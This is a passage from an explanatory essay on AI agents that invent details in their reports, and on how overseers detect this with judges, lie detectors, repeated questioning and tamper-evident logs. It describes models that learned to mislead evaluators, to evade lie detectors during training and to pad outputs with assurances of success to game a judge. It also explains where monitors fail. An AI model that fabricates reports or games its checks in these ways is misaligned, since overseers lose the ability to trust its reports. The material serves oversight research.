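| Judge | Standard instructions | Warned about false authority | After reviewing its own verdict for bias |
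|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

With standard instructions, Gemma did no better than chance. Confident wording misled all three judges much less often. They chose correctly at least 92% of the time when the wrong answer was assertive and the right one hesitant.

Warning the model before its verdict corrected more errors than having it review the verdict afterward. Of the 106 pairs Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong under standard instructions, the warning corrected 62 and the review 28. When the review failed, the model typically identified the citation correctly as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

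The gain from the warning may be partly misleading. In this test the answer with citations was always the wrong one, so a judge that rejected every answer with citations would have scored perfectly. The test can't show whether a warned judge still gives credit for genuine sources.

### Citations judged by their appearance

Many model judges have no search tool, so they can't look up citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied how four such judges compare answers to scientific questions. They took 169 pairs of answers and damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair, leaving its text unchanged. In separate trials, they changed the publication years to future years, changed them to wrong past years, scrambled the words of each title, and reassigned the web links so they no longer matched the titles.

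Altered years and scrambled titles reduced the judges' preference for the damaged answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Mismatched links reduced it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was statistically significant for just two of the four judges. Mismatched links resemble the chimeric references described earlier, because each part looks sound and only the combination is wrong. Anyone who opened a link would notice the error, but a judge that can't open links has little evidence of it.

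The larger effects don't prove that the judges knew the right years. All four judges penalized wrong past years more than future years, by 2.7 to 9.2 points, even though a reference from the future is obviously wrong. This may be because random past years made the sources look out of date. Hou and colleagues leave open how much the judges respond to whether a citation is valid.

The human judges in the same collection, who had access to the sources, were less likely to choose an answer if its in-text citations didn't match its reference list. The models showed no clear aversion to such mismatches. In a larger collection of 12,249 comparisons, both groups preferred answers that drew on a wider variety of sources, but the preference was about three to four times as strong in the models. These are correlations, so they don't establish that variety caused the preference. Still, training a model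 on the AI judges' verdicts might teach it to cite many different works without teaching it to cite them correctly.

### When invention pays

Suppose that an invented detail raises a report's score by b, and that a judge who finds it false subtracts a penalty c. If the judge finds it false with probability p, inventing the detail pays when:

b > p × c

With b = 0.05 and c = 1, inventing details raises the expected score whenever p is below 5%. If reports with invented details score slightly higher on average, training makes them more common without the model having to calculate this tradeoff.

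The chance of discovery varies by detail. The table uses the same b and c for three details from the test report, with made-up values for p.

| Invented detail | Chance that the judge finds it false | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 214 tests | 30% | −0.25 |
| 38.6 seconds | 3% | +0.02 |
| A stale cache | 0% | +0.05 |

Training with this judge would discourage invented test counts but encourage invented durations and mishaps. More generally, the inequality predicts that partial checking will shift invention toward details nobody can check, which human liars also favor. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result.

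An agent can also earn b honestly, by running the tests and copying the duration. Suppose this reduces its reward by k, which includes the time spent and any credit lost if the tests fail and the agent has to say so. Honest reporting then scores higher than invention when k is less than p × c. With a 3% chance of discovery and a penalty of 1, k must be below 0.03. Overseers can therefore favor honesty by making checks more likely to catch invented details, for example through random audits, or by reducing what an agent loses when it reports a failure.

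The inequality treats p as fixed. In practice a model may learn which inventions its judge misses, which lowers p as training goes on.

### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when models train on the approval of people who can't check everything. It uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method in which developers collect human ratings, train a *reward model* to predict them, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model.

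In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The researchers used an automatic stand-in for human judgment to reward the programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the stand-in rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

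Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on programming, but the models' answers were hardly more often correct. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after, with one of the reward models. On programming questions that it got wrong both times, the share rose by 18.3 points.

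These figures limit how strongly an evaluator's approval can indicate that an answer is correct. Even if evaluators had accepted every correct answer, they would have been only 2.4 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one before training, and only 1.5 times as likely afterward.

On the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or fabricated evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. Their faulty programs passed the evaluators' own tests, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and were harder to read. Nobody had designed the reward to encourage deception, but the evaluators' habits determined which errors remained, including the consistent fabrications in the reading task.

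The models were small by today's standards, at 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. An evaluator with an hour to search the passage might have caught much of the invented evidence. The researchers also tried a probe that reads a model's activations. It did no better than chance at identifying these errors, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

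### Training with a lie detector

Developers could give their judges a better lie detector and train the model on the resulting scores. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested whether such training makes a model honest or teaches it to fool the detector.

One dataset contains about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful response and a deceptive one. In one example, the model runs an app that has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident and gives its date. The deceptive one denies it and adds that usage rose by 12% that month. That figure is correct, so an overseer who checked only the figure would find no error.

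The detector was a simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 5% of the examples. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful response 1 point and a detected lie −1, so a lie scored higher than the truth only if the detector missed it. Cundy and Gleave used these scores to simulate a human rater's choices between responses, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on those choices.

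They compared two training methods. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to each question and a reward model scores them. In DPO, the model learns from pairs of responses written before training, with one response in each pair marked as preferred. The table gives results for three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labeling | Trained model's responses that were lies |
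|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly as the detector got worse, and models trained with a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies gave deceptive responses to most questions. With DPO, the share of lies rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

The inequality predicts a much lower turning point for GRPO. Compared with telling the truth, an undetected lie gains 1 point and a detected one loses 2, so b is 1 and c is 3. Lying should then score better on average than telling the truth only if the detector catches fewer than one lie in three. But the detector's catch rates of 57% and 70% were measured on lies already in the collection. During training, the model can find other lies that the detector misses, and the trained models evaded the detector almost every time, so p was close to zero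 for those lies.

This also helps explain the difference between the methods. A model trained with GRPO generates several responses to the same question and learns which scored best. A model trained with DPO gets one fixed pair of responses per question, so it can learn that raters often prefer lies but has little chance to learn which wording gets past the detector.

GRPO includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which here had already learned to be mostly honest. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of responses. When the detector caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. With the weakest penalty, every response followed one template. It began with a note that the model was responding with caution, continued with "Initial reports suggest" and filled in short phrases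 from the background information. The model had learned to combine a cautious tone with details from the context, which the detector accepted.

Letting the detector wrongly flag 1% of truthful responses instead of 0.1% raised the share of lies it caught from about 68% to about 91%, which was enough for GRPO to produce mostly honest models. In this scheme a flag only sends the response to a more careful reviewer, so the extra false alarms would take up review time but would not punish honest responses.

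Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods that explore less, and a strong penalty for drifting from an honest model. They also advise keeping a separate monitor out of training, to see whether the model has adapted to the detector. Their evidence comes from one collection of questions and from small models. Detectors improve as models get larger, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

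Earlier work has had mixed results. When Baker and colleagues penalized reasoning traces that revealed a plan to cheat, the traces changed so that they no longer triggered the monitor. Training on the content of traces in this way would weaken them as evidence. But Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by using a probe to help choose among a model's responses.

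### Assurances of success

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to imitate the software that agents use. When an agent writes a command, the model predicts what a real computer would return, without running the command. Every output is fabricated in the sense used here, but nobody is deceived, because the purpose is to give agents a simulated environment.

A language-model judge scored most of the training outputs for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The simulator learned to add remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. An agent's work report could contain the same remark, and a judge with only the report could not tell whether the operation had run.

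The developers made three changes. Part of the reward came from a program that checked for the correct result, regardless of wording. The judge saw only the predicted output, not the simulator's reasoning, so it could not read any praise there. The judge also had to compare deterministic content exactly against the true output, so an assurance of success in such a passage earned nothing.

That last rule can't cover details that differ each time a command runs, such as timestamps and the numbers a computer assigns to running programs, so the judge's instructions allowed them to vary. In a simulated test run, the judge could require the right number of tests but would have to accept any plausible duration. This is the same division as in the table of invented details, and it arises even when the judge has the true output.

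Yang and colleagues cite another system with the same habit, an assistant called SALMON that ended its answers by declaring them helpful or perfect until its developers added a principle against judging its own performance. Some judges resist the crudest versions. In one test that Yang and colleagues cite, a fixed persuasive reply that ignored the question won less than 1% of comparisons, although more elaborate attacks on the judge succeeded.

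### Rewarding apparent authenticity

*Qwen-AgentWorld* also tried rewarding authenticity directly, by having a judge decide whether an output could plausibly have come from a real computer. The simulator barely improved. The judge rejected too many good outputs, and when a prediction was almost identical to the real output, asking the judge which of the two was real gave a reward that was mostly noise. A judge that sees only text cannot distinguish genuine outputs from fabricated ones once they look the same.

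A program that scores authenticity gives a steadier signal, but fine-tuning can easily raise a model's scores. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can write like people in the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. One measure uses a classifier trained to distinguish genuine passages of the period from language models' imitations. The classifier was correct on 88% of new passages. A model would score about 100 on this measure if the classifier couldn't tell its writing from genuine prose.

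None of the models scored above 33 without further training by the researchers. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1, its score rose from 11.9 to 88.4. The other results were mixed:

| Measure, out of 100 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like human writing of the period | 11.9 | 88.4 |
| Matches the style of the right date | 65.8 | 98.9 |
| Writes new passages that fit the context | 44.0 | 53.8 |
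| Fills gaps in real passages | 65.6 | 38.9 |
| Knowledge and inference | 68.9 | 62.7 |

The fine-tuned model wrote much more convincing period prose and fitted the requested context somewhat better, but it became worse at restoring missing text and answering factual questions. An overseer who used the authenticity score as a general measure of trustworthiness would have preferred the fine-tuned model despite these losses. Underwood and colleagues advise readers not to give the score much weight, because fine-tuning can easily raise it.

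### Learning what the grader wants

The simulator could have learned one trick that worked on one judge. A model may also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and supplying it. Training on varied tasks could favor this strategy because every training task has a reward, while inventing timings helps only when a judge rewards them.

If models do learn to seek reward in this general way, correcting one judge's preference for detail may not be enough. A reward-seeking model could report carefully when it predicts that the judge will compare its report with the transcript, and invent details when it predicts that the judge will read only the report. Accurate reports in the first case would then be weak evidence that the model is honest in the second.

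### Honest reports or better fabrications

The case for using checks in training is that a developer has to reward something, and a judge with no checks already rewards fabrication, as the evaluators in the reading task did unintentionally. The more accurate the check, the fewer lies a model can find that score well, and at some point telling the truth becomes the easiest way to score well. The models trained with the 95% detector reached that point, even though an undetected lie still received twice the reward of the truth.

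Training can also make judges less easily misled. Lai and colleagues trained two models on pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to appeal to a judge's known biases. The models' error rates as judges fell from 14.3% to 13.3% and from 21.5% to 20.3%, whereas training on the original pairs raised them to 20.6% and 23.2%. The improvement over the untrained models is small, but the results suggest that ordinary preference data can make a judge less accurate and that better data can avoid this.

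The argument against training on a detector's verdicts is that it removes the fabrications the detector can catch and leaves those it can't. A mediocre detector may be useful as long as nobody trains on its verdicts, since it catches some lies and nothing trains the model to evade it. Using the same detector in training can produce a model that lies more often and that the detector no longer catches. The developer may then see fewer alarms and conclude that the model has become more honest.

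The likely outcome depends on how well the check works on the lies the model learns to tell. A detection rate measured before training can't establish that, because it was measured on older lies. A developer can get a better estimate by checking a sample of the trained model's outputs against evidence not used in training.

None of the experiments described here rewarded richness of detail alone and then measured how many consistent but invented details followed. Wen and colleagues rewarded human approval, Cundy and Gleave rewarded undetected lies, and the judge in *Qwen-AgentWorld* scored several qualities at once. A direct test could train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, with judges that give the same bonus for detail. One judge would get only the agent's report, and the other would also get the execution transcript. Researchers would then sort the details in each agent's later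 reports into true ones, false ones that the transcript contradicts, and invented ones that no record could contradict. If the prediction about uncheckable details is right, training with the second judge would eliminate most false test counts, but both agents would still invent causes for failures that the transcript doesn't explain.

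## Questions a prepared story has not anticipated

An overseer can also ask an author for a detail the author had no reason to prepare. In the story of Susanna, which Catholic and Orthodox Bibles include in the Book of Daniel, two elders accuse Susanna of meeting a lover under a tree in her garden. She is about to be executed when Daniel separates the elders and asks each one which tree it was. One names a mastic and the other an evergreen oak, which is far larger, so everyone can see that they lied.

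If the elders had really seen the couple, both could have remembered the same tree without discussing it. But they were lying and had not agreed on a tree, so each had to guess. If the garden has five kinds of tree, two liars who each guess at random will name the same one 20% of the time. Two honest witnesses who are each right 90% of the time, and otherwise pick one of the other trees at random, will agree about 81% of the time. Honest witnesses are therefore about four times as likely as liars to agree, and liars are about four times as likely as honest witnesses to disagree.

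These figures hold only if the question concerns something that honest witnesses would have noticed but liars would not have thought to agree on beforehand, and if neither witness hears the other's answer.

### Interviews with people

*Outsmarting the Liars*, by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, describes a 2009 experiment that tried Daniel's method on pairs of people. Some pairs had eaten lunch together at a restaurant, and the others pretended they had. All had time to prepare before an interviewer questioned each person alone. Agreement on expected questions, such as what they did in the restaurant, did not separate the honest pairs from the liars. But the liars agreed less when the interviewer asked where the nearest diners sat or asked for a sketch of the room. Using these answers, the researchers classified up to 80% of pairs correctly.

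Liars do well on expected questions because they rehearse. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) explains that liars repeat what they planned to say, while honest people reconstruct the event from memory, gaining and losing details each time. Lying groups are therefore often as consistent as honest ones, and sometimes more so. An investigator who asks only predictable questions and trusts the more consistent group may believe the liars.

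A surprising request can also help when only one person is interviewed. In another experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe, 31 people collected a device from a contact, and 16 of them then lied about where. When the interviewer asked for a sketch of the place, 12 of the 15 honest people included the contact, compared with two of the 16 liars. Only eight of the honest people had mentioned the contact when describing the place in words. Drawing probably made them notice that the contact was missing from the sketch.

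Later tests have been less encouraging. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which interviews designed to make lying harder led to 71% correct classifications, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Critics pointed out that the 71% figure combined statistical analyses of the answers, which were right 78% of the time, with people's judgments, which were right only 62% of the time.

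In Parkhouse and Ormerod's experiment, 60 people ran an errand across a university campus and 60 pretended they had. Ten interviewers questioned them one at a time and judged whether they were honest, and 111 other people later judged transcripts.

| Type of question | Interviewers correct | Transcript readers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 48% | 52% |
| Unexpected, about planning the errand | 50% | 58% |
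| Unexpected, about places and times | 65% | 68% |

None of the interviewers' results was reliably better than chance, but with only 40 interviews per row, the experiment could have missed a real improvement. Honest people found the unexpected questions harder than the expected ones by about as much as liars did, which undermines the usual theory that such questions strain only liars.

Two other studies found no useful difference. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (2019), Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer interviewed 77 students who planned to install either a harmless program or a virus on a university computer. Honest and lying students gave equally detailed and plausible answers, even to unexpected questions. In *Cultural differences in the efficacy of unexpected questions, sketching, and timeline methods* (2023), Tache, Warmelink and colleagues tested recent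 migrants to the UK and found that neither unexpected questions nor sketches distinguished the liars.

These failures mostly come from research that looked for signs of lying in one person's answers, whereas Daniel compared two people's. Vernham and colleagues report accuracy of roughly 60% to 100% in studies that compared the answers of group members questioned separately. But they found only 20 studies of verbal deception in groups, so the method's advantage is plausible rather than well established.

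Honest people also make mistakes when a question surprises them. In *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and choice reaction times*, honest participants averaged 0.15 wrong answers to expected questions and 4.45 to unexpected ones, while liars averaged 12.95 wrong answers to the unexpected questions. An interviewer therefore needs to know how many errors honest people make.

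Liars can prepare for the method too. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* warns that once it is widely known, they may add locations and other obscure details to their stories in advance. Asking about more trivial details may not help. In the repeated interviews described in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, contradictions about peripheral details were no better at exposing liars than contradictions about central ones.

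### Asking a model again

A program can ask a language model the same question repeatedly from the same point in a conversation, which an interviewer can't do with a witness. It saves the conversation, asks the question, records the answer, restores the saved version and asks again. If the model has learned the fact well, it usually gives one answer most of the probability, so the repeated answers agree. Otherwise, the probability is spread over several plausible answers, and the repeated answers tend to differ.

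SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, uses this to look for invented statements. It generates several more answers to the same question and checks whether they support each sentence of the first one. A related measure, *semantic entropy*, groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In the simplest version, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Five answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0 bits, four matching answers and one different one give 0.72, and five different answers give 2.32. A low value means the model's answer is stable, but the answer can still be false, since a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time.

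*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, 2023) applied the idea to citations. An overseer can ask the model directly whether a cited work exists, or indirectly by giving the title and asking who wrote it. The overseer asks the indirect question several times, each time without the original citation in view so that the model can't copy the names, and then compares the lists of authors. Models including GPT-4 often named inconsistent authors for invented works but accurately recalled who wrote real ones.

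The check can reject a real reference if the paper is obscure and the model doesn't know who wrote it. It can also accept a false reference that uses a real paper's title, because the model may consistently name that paper's true authors. Comparing the model's answers with the authors in the citation would catch the second error.

### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy are methods for detecting mistakes, but *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that similar consistency checks could detect lies. The paper defines a lie as a false answer to a question that the model normally answers correctly. Asking GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?" was useless because it never answered yes.

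After a suspected lie, their own detector asks the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions about other things, returning the conversation to the same point before each one. Some of the questions mention lying. Others ask for facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, or have no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. A classifier trained on lies and truthful answers by GPT-3.5 then uses the 48 replies to estimate the probability that the earlier statement was a lie.

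On new factual questions, the detector almost always gave lies a higher probability of being lies than it gave truthful answers. In role-playing scenarios where the model had a motive to lie, such as selling a dog from an unhealthy breed, it ranked a random lie above a random truthful answer 76% of the time.

The detector seems to respond to a model's tendency to go on lying. It can flag a model that has been told to lie but has not yet lied. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with false ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It would therefore probably miss an agent that lost track of its work and filled in a plausible number of tests.

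Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested a version of this method on current open models. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted. When two Qwen models were instructed to lie about trivia, the median balanced accuracy was 0.85. On 13 versions of these models that the researchers had trained to conceal something, it was 0.50, the same as guessing.

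Training may not be the main cause of this drop. The method also did little better than guessing when untrained versions were following an instruction to conceal the user's gender, so it may not work for this kind of lie. The threshold for calling something a lie also mattered. Even on the trained models, the method ranked lies above honest answers 62% of the time, slightly better than chance.

One of the trained models shows how an indirect question can succeed. The researchers had taught it that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. But when asked to translate the user's sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, a task its training had not prepared it for, it wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form.

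### Five sessions and one failed test

In the opening example, the agent reports that one test failed at first because of a stale cache, but it doesn't name the test. The developer could save the agent's session, open five copies and ask each one which test failed first. The copies need the saved text because new sessions without it would have no information about the failure. If the agent ran the tests and the output is still in its context window, each copy can read the name there. If the agent made up the failure, each copy has to choose one of the 214 tests.

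If the five copies name five different tests, they are probably not reading a record. Copies that pick at random from 214 tests would give five different names about 95% of the time. Before drawing this conclusion, the developer should check that the answers refer to different tests, since one copy might give a test's name and another the file that contains it.

An honest agent's copies might also disagree if the scaffolding deleted the old output to save space. If this happens in 10% of honest sessions, and the copies then guess instead of admitting that they don't know, five different names are about ten times as likely when the agent made up the failure. That would raise the probability that it made up the failure from 50% to about 91%. But the agent may have run the tests and made up only the failure, so the developer still needs to find out whether the suite passed.

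If all five copies were guessing, with every test equally likely, the chance that they would name the same test would be about one in two billion. But models favor some guesses over others, and a report that blames a stale cache makes a test with "cache" in its name an obvious choice. The table assumes that the copies agree in 90% of sessions where the failure really happened.

| How copies choose if the agent made up the failure | Chance that all five agree | Likelihood ratio in favor of a real failure |
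|---|---|---|
| Evenly among 214 tests | About 1 in 2 billion | Almost 2 billion |
| The same test 80% of the time | 33% | 2.7 |
| The same test 95% of the time | 77% | 1.2 |
| Always the same test | 100% | 0.9 |

The last row applies if the software always picks the most probable next token, because identical copies should then give identical answers. Asking 20 copies would reduce the 33% in the second row to about 1%, but it wouldn't help in the last row. A better question, such as how many hundredths of a second the failed run took, has many equally plausible answers.

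### Agreement without an event

Agreement among five copies of one agent is not independent confirmation, because the copies share the same weights and saved text. Some agents in Gurram's experiments invented tool results. If an agent had also written a false test output earlier in the session, every copy would read it and give the same precise duration for a run that never took place. A file of notes could keep separate sessions consistent in the same way.

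Sessions can also agree without sharing notes. In *Another Blueprint in the Wall*, Khadangi (2026) studied how AI models describe their own design by putting the same three requests to GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in ten separate sessions per model. The first request asked the model to imagine an audience that included children, one of whom wanted to know what the model would prefer to become "architecturally", and demanded full transparency about its present limits. The second said the child was a mathematics champion who wanted details, and the third asked for a complete diagram.

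Most of the 60 sessions produced similar designs, with a lasting internal workspace, a variable amount of computation, several kinds of memory, specialist modules and a step for checking results. Some designs gave precise figures, such as GPT-6 Astra's 128 working slots and maximum of 32 rounds of computation, or Grok 4.6's 48 blocks. All 20 sessions with the two Claude models produced designs that could read text as bytes, the units in which computers store it.

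The models could have produced this last pattern by learning the same ideas from the same papers, since published research already describes byte-based models and nearly all the other components. A reader could still mistake it for a leak of Anthropic's plans. Many replies included a warning that the design was hypothetical or that the model couldn't inspect itself, but a reader may forget the warning after pages of equations and dimensions. Khadangi calls the result a *blueprint mirage*, a detailed and stable account that appears to have a better source than the evidence supports.

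Using models from different companies did not remove the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 arranged their designs differently but included very similar components. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues trusted answers when two agents agreed, but such agreement may reflect what both models learned from the same literature.

When Khadangi removed the children from the request, the designs varied much more. The comparison is qualitative, and the original request also pressed the models to be open and warned that refusing could harm the children, so it is unclear which part mattered. Still, a consistency check could have rated the same models' accounts as stable or unstable depending on the imagined audience.

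Ten matching sessions are good evidence that a model tends to give a certain account when asked in a certain way, but they can't establish whether the account describes a real system. Establishing that would require evidence such as the model's weights, its code or its developer's documentation, and none of the conversations gave access to the private designs.

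## Records the author does not control

Further questions to the agent only give the developer more answers from the same author. But the agent did not write the test output that its scaffolding saved, so if it invented the 38.6 seconds, that output will show a different time or no run at all. Even a detail that is easy to invent is still useful evidence when a record that the author could not write or alter would show if it were false.

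Yue Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves why a record used to check an agent has to come from someone else. Suppose an agent sends three emails, two with permission and one without, and leaves the unpermitted one out of its log. The log would look the same if the agent had sent only the two permitted emails. A rule that reads only this log must give the same verdict in both cases, so it can't confirm that every email had permission without sometimes being wrong. The log of a mail gateway, a server that all outgoing email passes through, would differ between the two cases.

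Such a claim is easier to disprove than to confirm. One email sent without permission disproves it, as long as the list of permissions is complete. Confirming it requires a record that would include any such email.

### Logs that reveal later changes

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same hash. In a *hash-chained log*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes entry 5 from a failed test to a pass, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. Correcting entry 6 changes that entry's hash too, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry to hide the change.

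Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute its hashes in moments, so a plain hash chain doesn't stop them. Mixing a secret key into each hash stops people who lack the key. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), the check detected all 500 attempts to change, delete, reorder or forge entries without the key. But an operator who holds the key can still rewrite the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, points out that if somebody cuts off the last entries, the rest is still a valid chain. An overseer can close both gaps by having an outside party keep the latest hash and the number of entries.

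Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a log of this kind. Their program combines the hashes of every 100 events into one hash and publishes it on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counted how often each version of the system detected the change.

| Tampering | Hash chain alone | Chain with batches | Chain, batches and published hashes |
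|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing different logs to different readers | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the final entry, because no later entry held its hash. Recording each event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, and publishing the hashes would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events at the fees the researchers assumed. At one event per second, an operator would have at most about 100 seconds to alter an event before its hash became public.

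Publishing hashes can't make the original entries true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the scaffolding of the coding tool aider so that it wrote false records as it ran. The scaffolding left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. All 28 records passed the scaffolding's own hash-chain check because nobody had changed them afterward.

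### A second record

Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the scaffolding, the software that ran the agent. Their remedy was a separate program that logged all traffic between the scaffolding and the model, every process the agent started, and every file it changed. They compared this log with the scaffolding's own record to find entries that were missing from that record or had been added to it.

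In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also found a fault that nobody had planted, in 19 of the 28 runs by the coding agent SWE-agent. When the agent rejected a reply from the model, it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, and the records still looked complete.

People and models that read only the scaffolding's record did much worse. On another set of 115 records and their altered copies, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The model was therefore about ten times as likely to flag an altered record as an original, and the human majority about four times as likely.

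In the hardest case, the scaffolding changed the output of a failing test to a pass before it reached the model or the logged traffic. But the outside log had also saved the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops to indicate success or failure. The exit codes revealed the false pass in all 11 runs where a test had failed. A developer who doubts that a test suite passed could also check its exit code.

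### Receipts from the service

An outside log still depends on whoever operates it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a design called Sello, in which the record comes from the service the agent dealt with. Sello relies on *digital signatures*. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data.

1. The agent's owner has it carry an access token, a signed digital pass that includes the owner's public encryption key.
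2. The agent presents the token when it calls a service. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of what it received and returned.
4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and submits it to a public log that independent witnesses monitor.
5. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

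| Private key | Who holds it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| For signing tokens | The issuer of the token | The agent replacing the owner's encryption key with another |
| For signing receipts | The service | The agent or its operator forging or altering a receipt |
| For decrypting receipts | The owner | Anybody else reading the receipts in the public log |

In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a public log. Each receipt was 467 bytes.

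For the test report, the developer could require the agent to use a separate testing service that signs its results. An agent that ran the tests on its own machine would have no receipt. More generally, an agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no trace in the log, so the owner can't tell whether it acted or did nothing. A log operator could also return ten valid receipts and withhold ten others. The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part, and when Figuera wrote in May 2026, none did.

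### Tying a claim to its evidence

An agent can attach a valid log to a claim that the log doesn't support. Suppose a testing service signs a log on Monday showing that 214 tests passed. On Tuesday the agent changes the code, skips the tests and attaches Monday's log to a report that the current code passes. The signature is valid and everything in the log is true, but the log covers only the code as it was on Monday.

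Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, designed a receipt that binds each claim to its evidence. It contains:

- the exact words of the claim and their position in the agent's answer
- the source passage, its position and the version of the source
- a hash of everything the agent did, in order, up to the answer
- a final hash that covers all of these together

If somebody moves the receipt to another claim, or replaces the passage with one from an older version, the final hash no longer matches. The hashes require no secret key, so the design relies on the program that records the run being trustworthy. Somebody who could replace the whole record could also recompute the hashes, which would then not reveal the change unless an outside party held the originals.

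The researchers made 1,280 substitutions of this kind, and the check caught 1,275. When they swapped only the claim, it caught 99%. Linking a citation to a log only by a shared run number exposed 23% of these swaps, because the citation and the log were each still valid separately.

A receipt can be valid even if the passage doesn't support the claim. In another test, Hu and colleagues had people judge 384 pairs of claims and passages, then compared those judgments with several automatic checks.

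| Automatic check | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receipt is valid | 99.0% | 93.8% | 1.06 |
| The claim and passage share enough words | 88.5% | 32.3% | 2.7 |
| A language model judges that the passage supports the claim | 88.5% | 12.0% | 7.4 |
| They share enough words, the numbers, names and dates match, and no listed opposites appear | 85.4% | 7.3% | 11.7 |

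A valid receipt was almost no evidence of support. It did establish which passage and which run the overseer should examine.

### What a signature does not prove

A signature doesn't make the signed content true. The web standards body W3C points this out in its *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a standard for signed digital documents such as diplomas. For example, some Nikon cameras can sign photographs to show where they came from. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Adam Horshack exploited a flaw in one model to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane. Nikon then announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued for the feature, as Digital Camera World reported in *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

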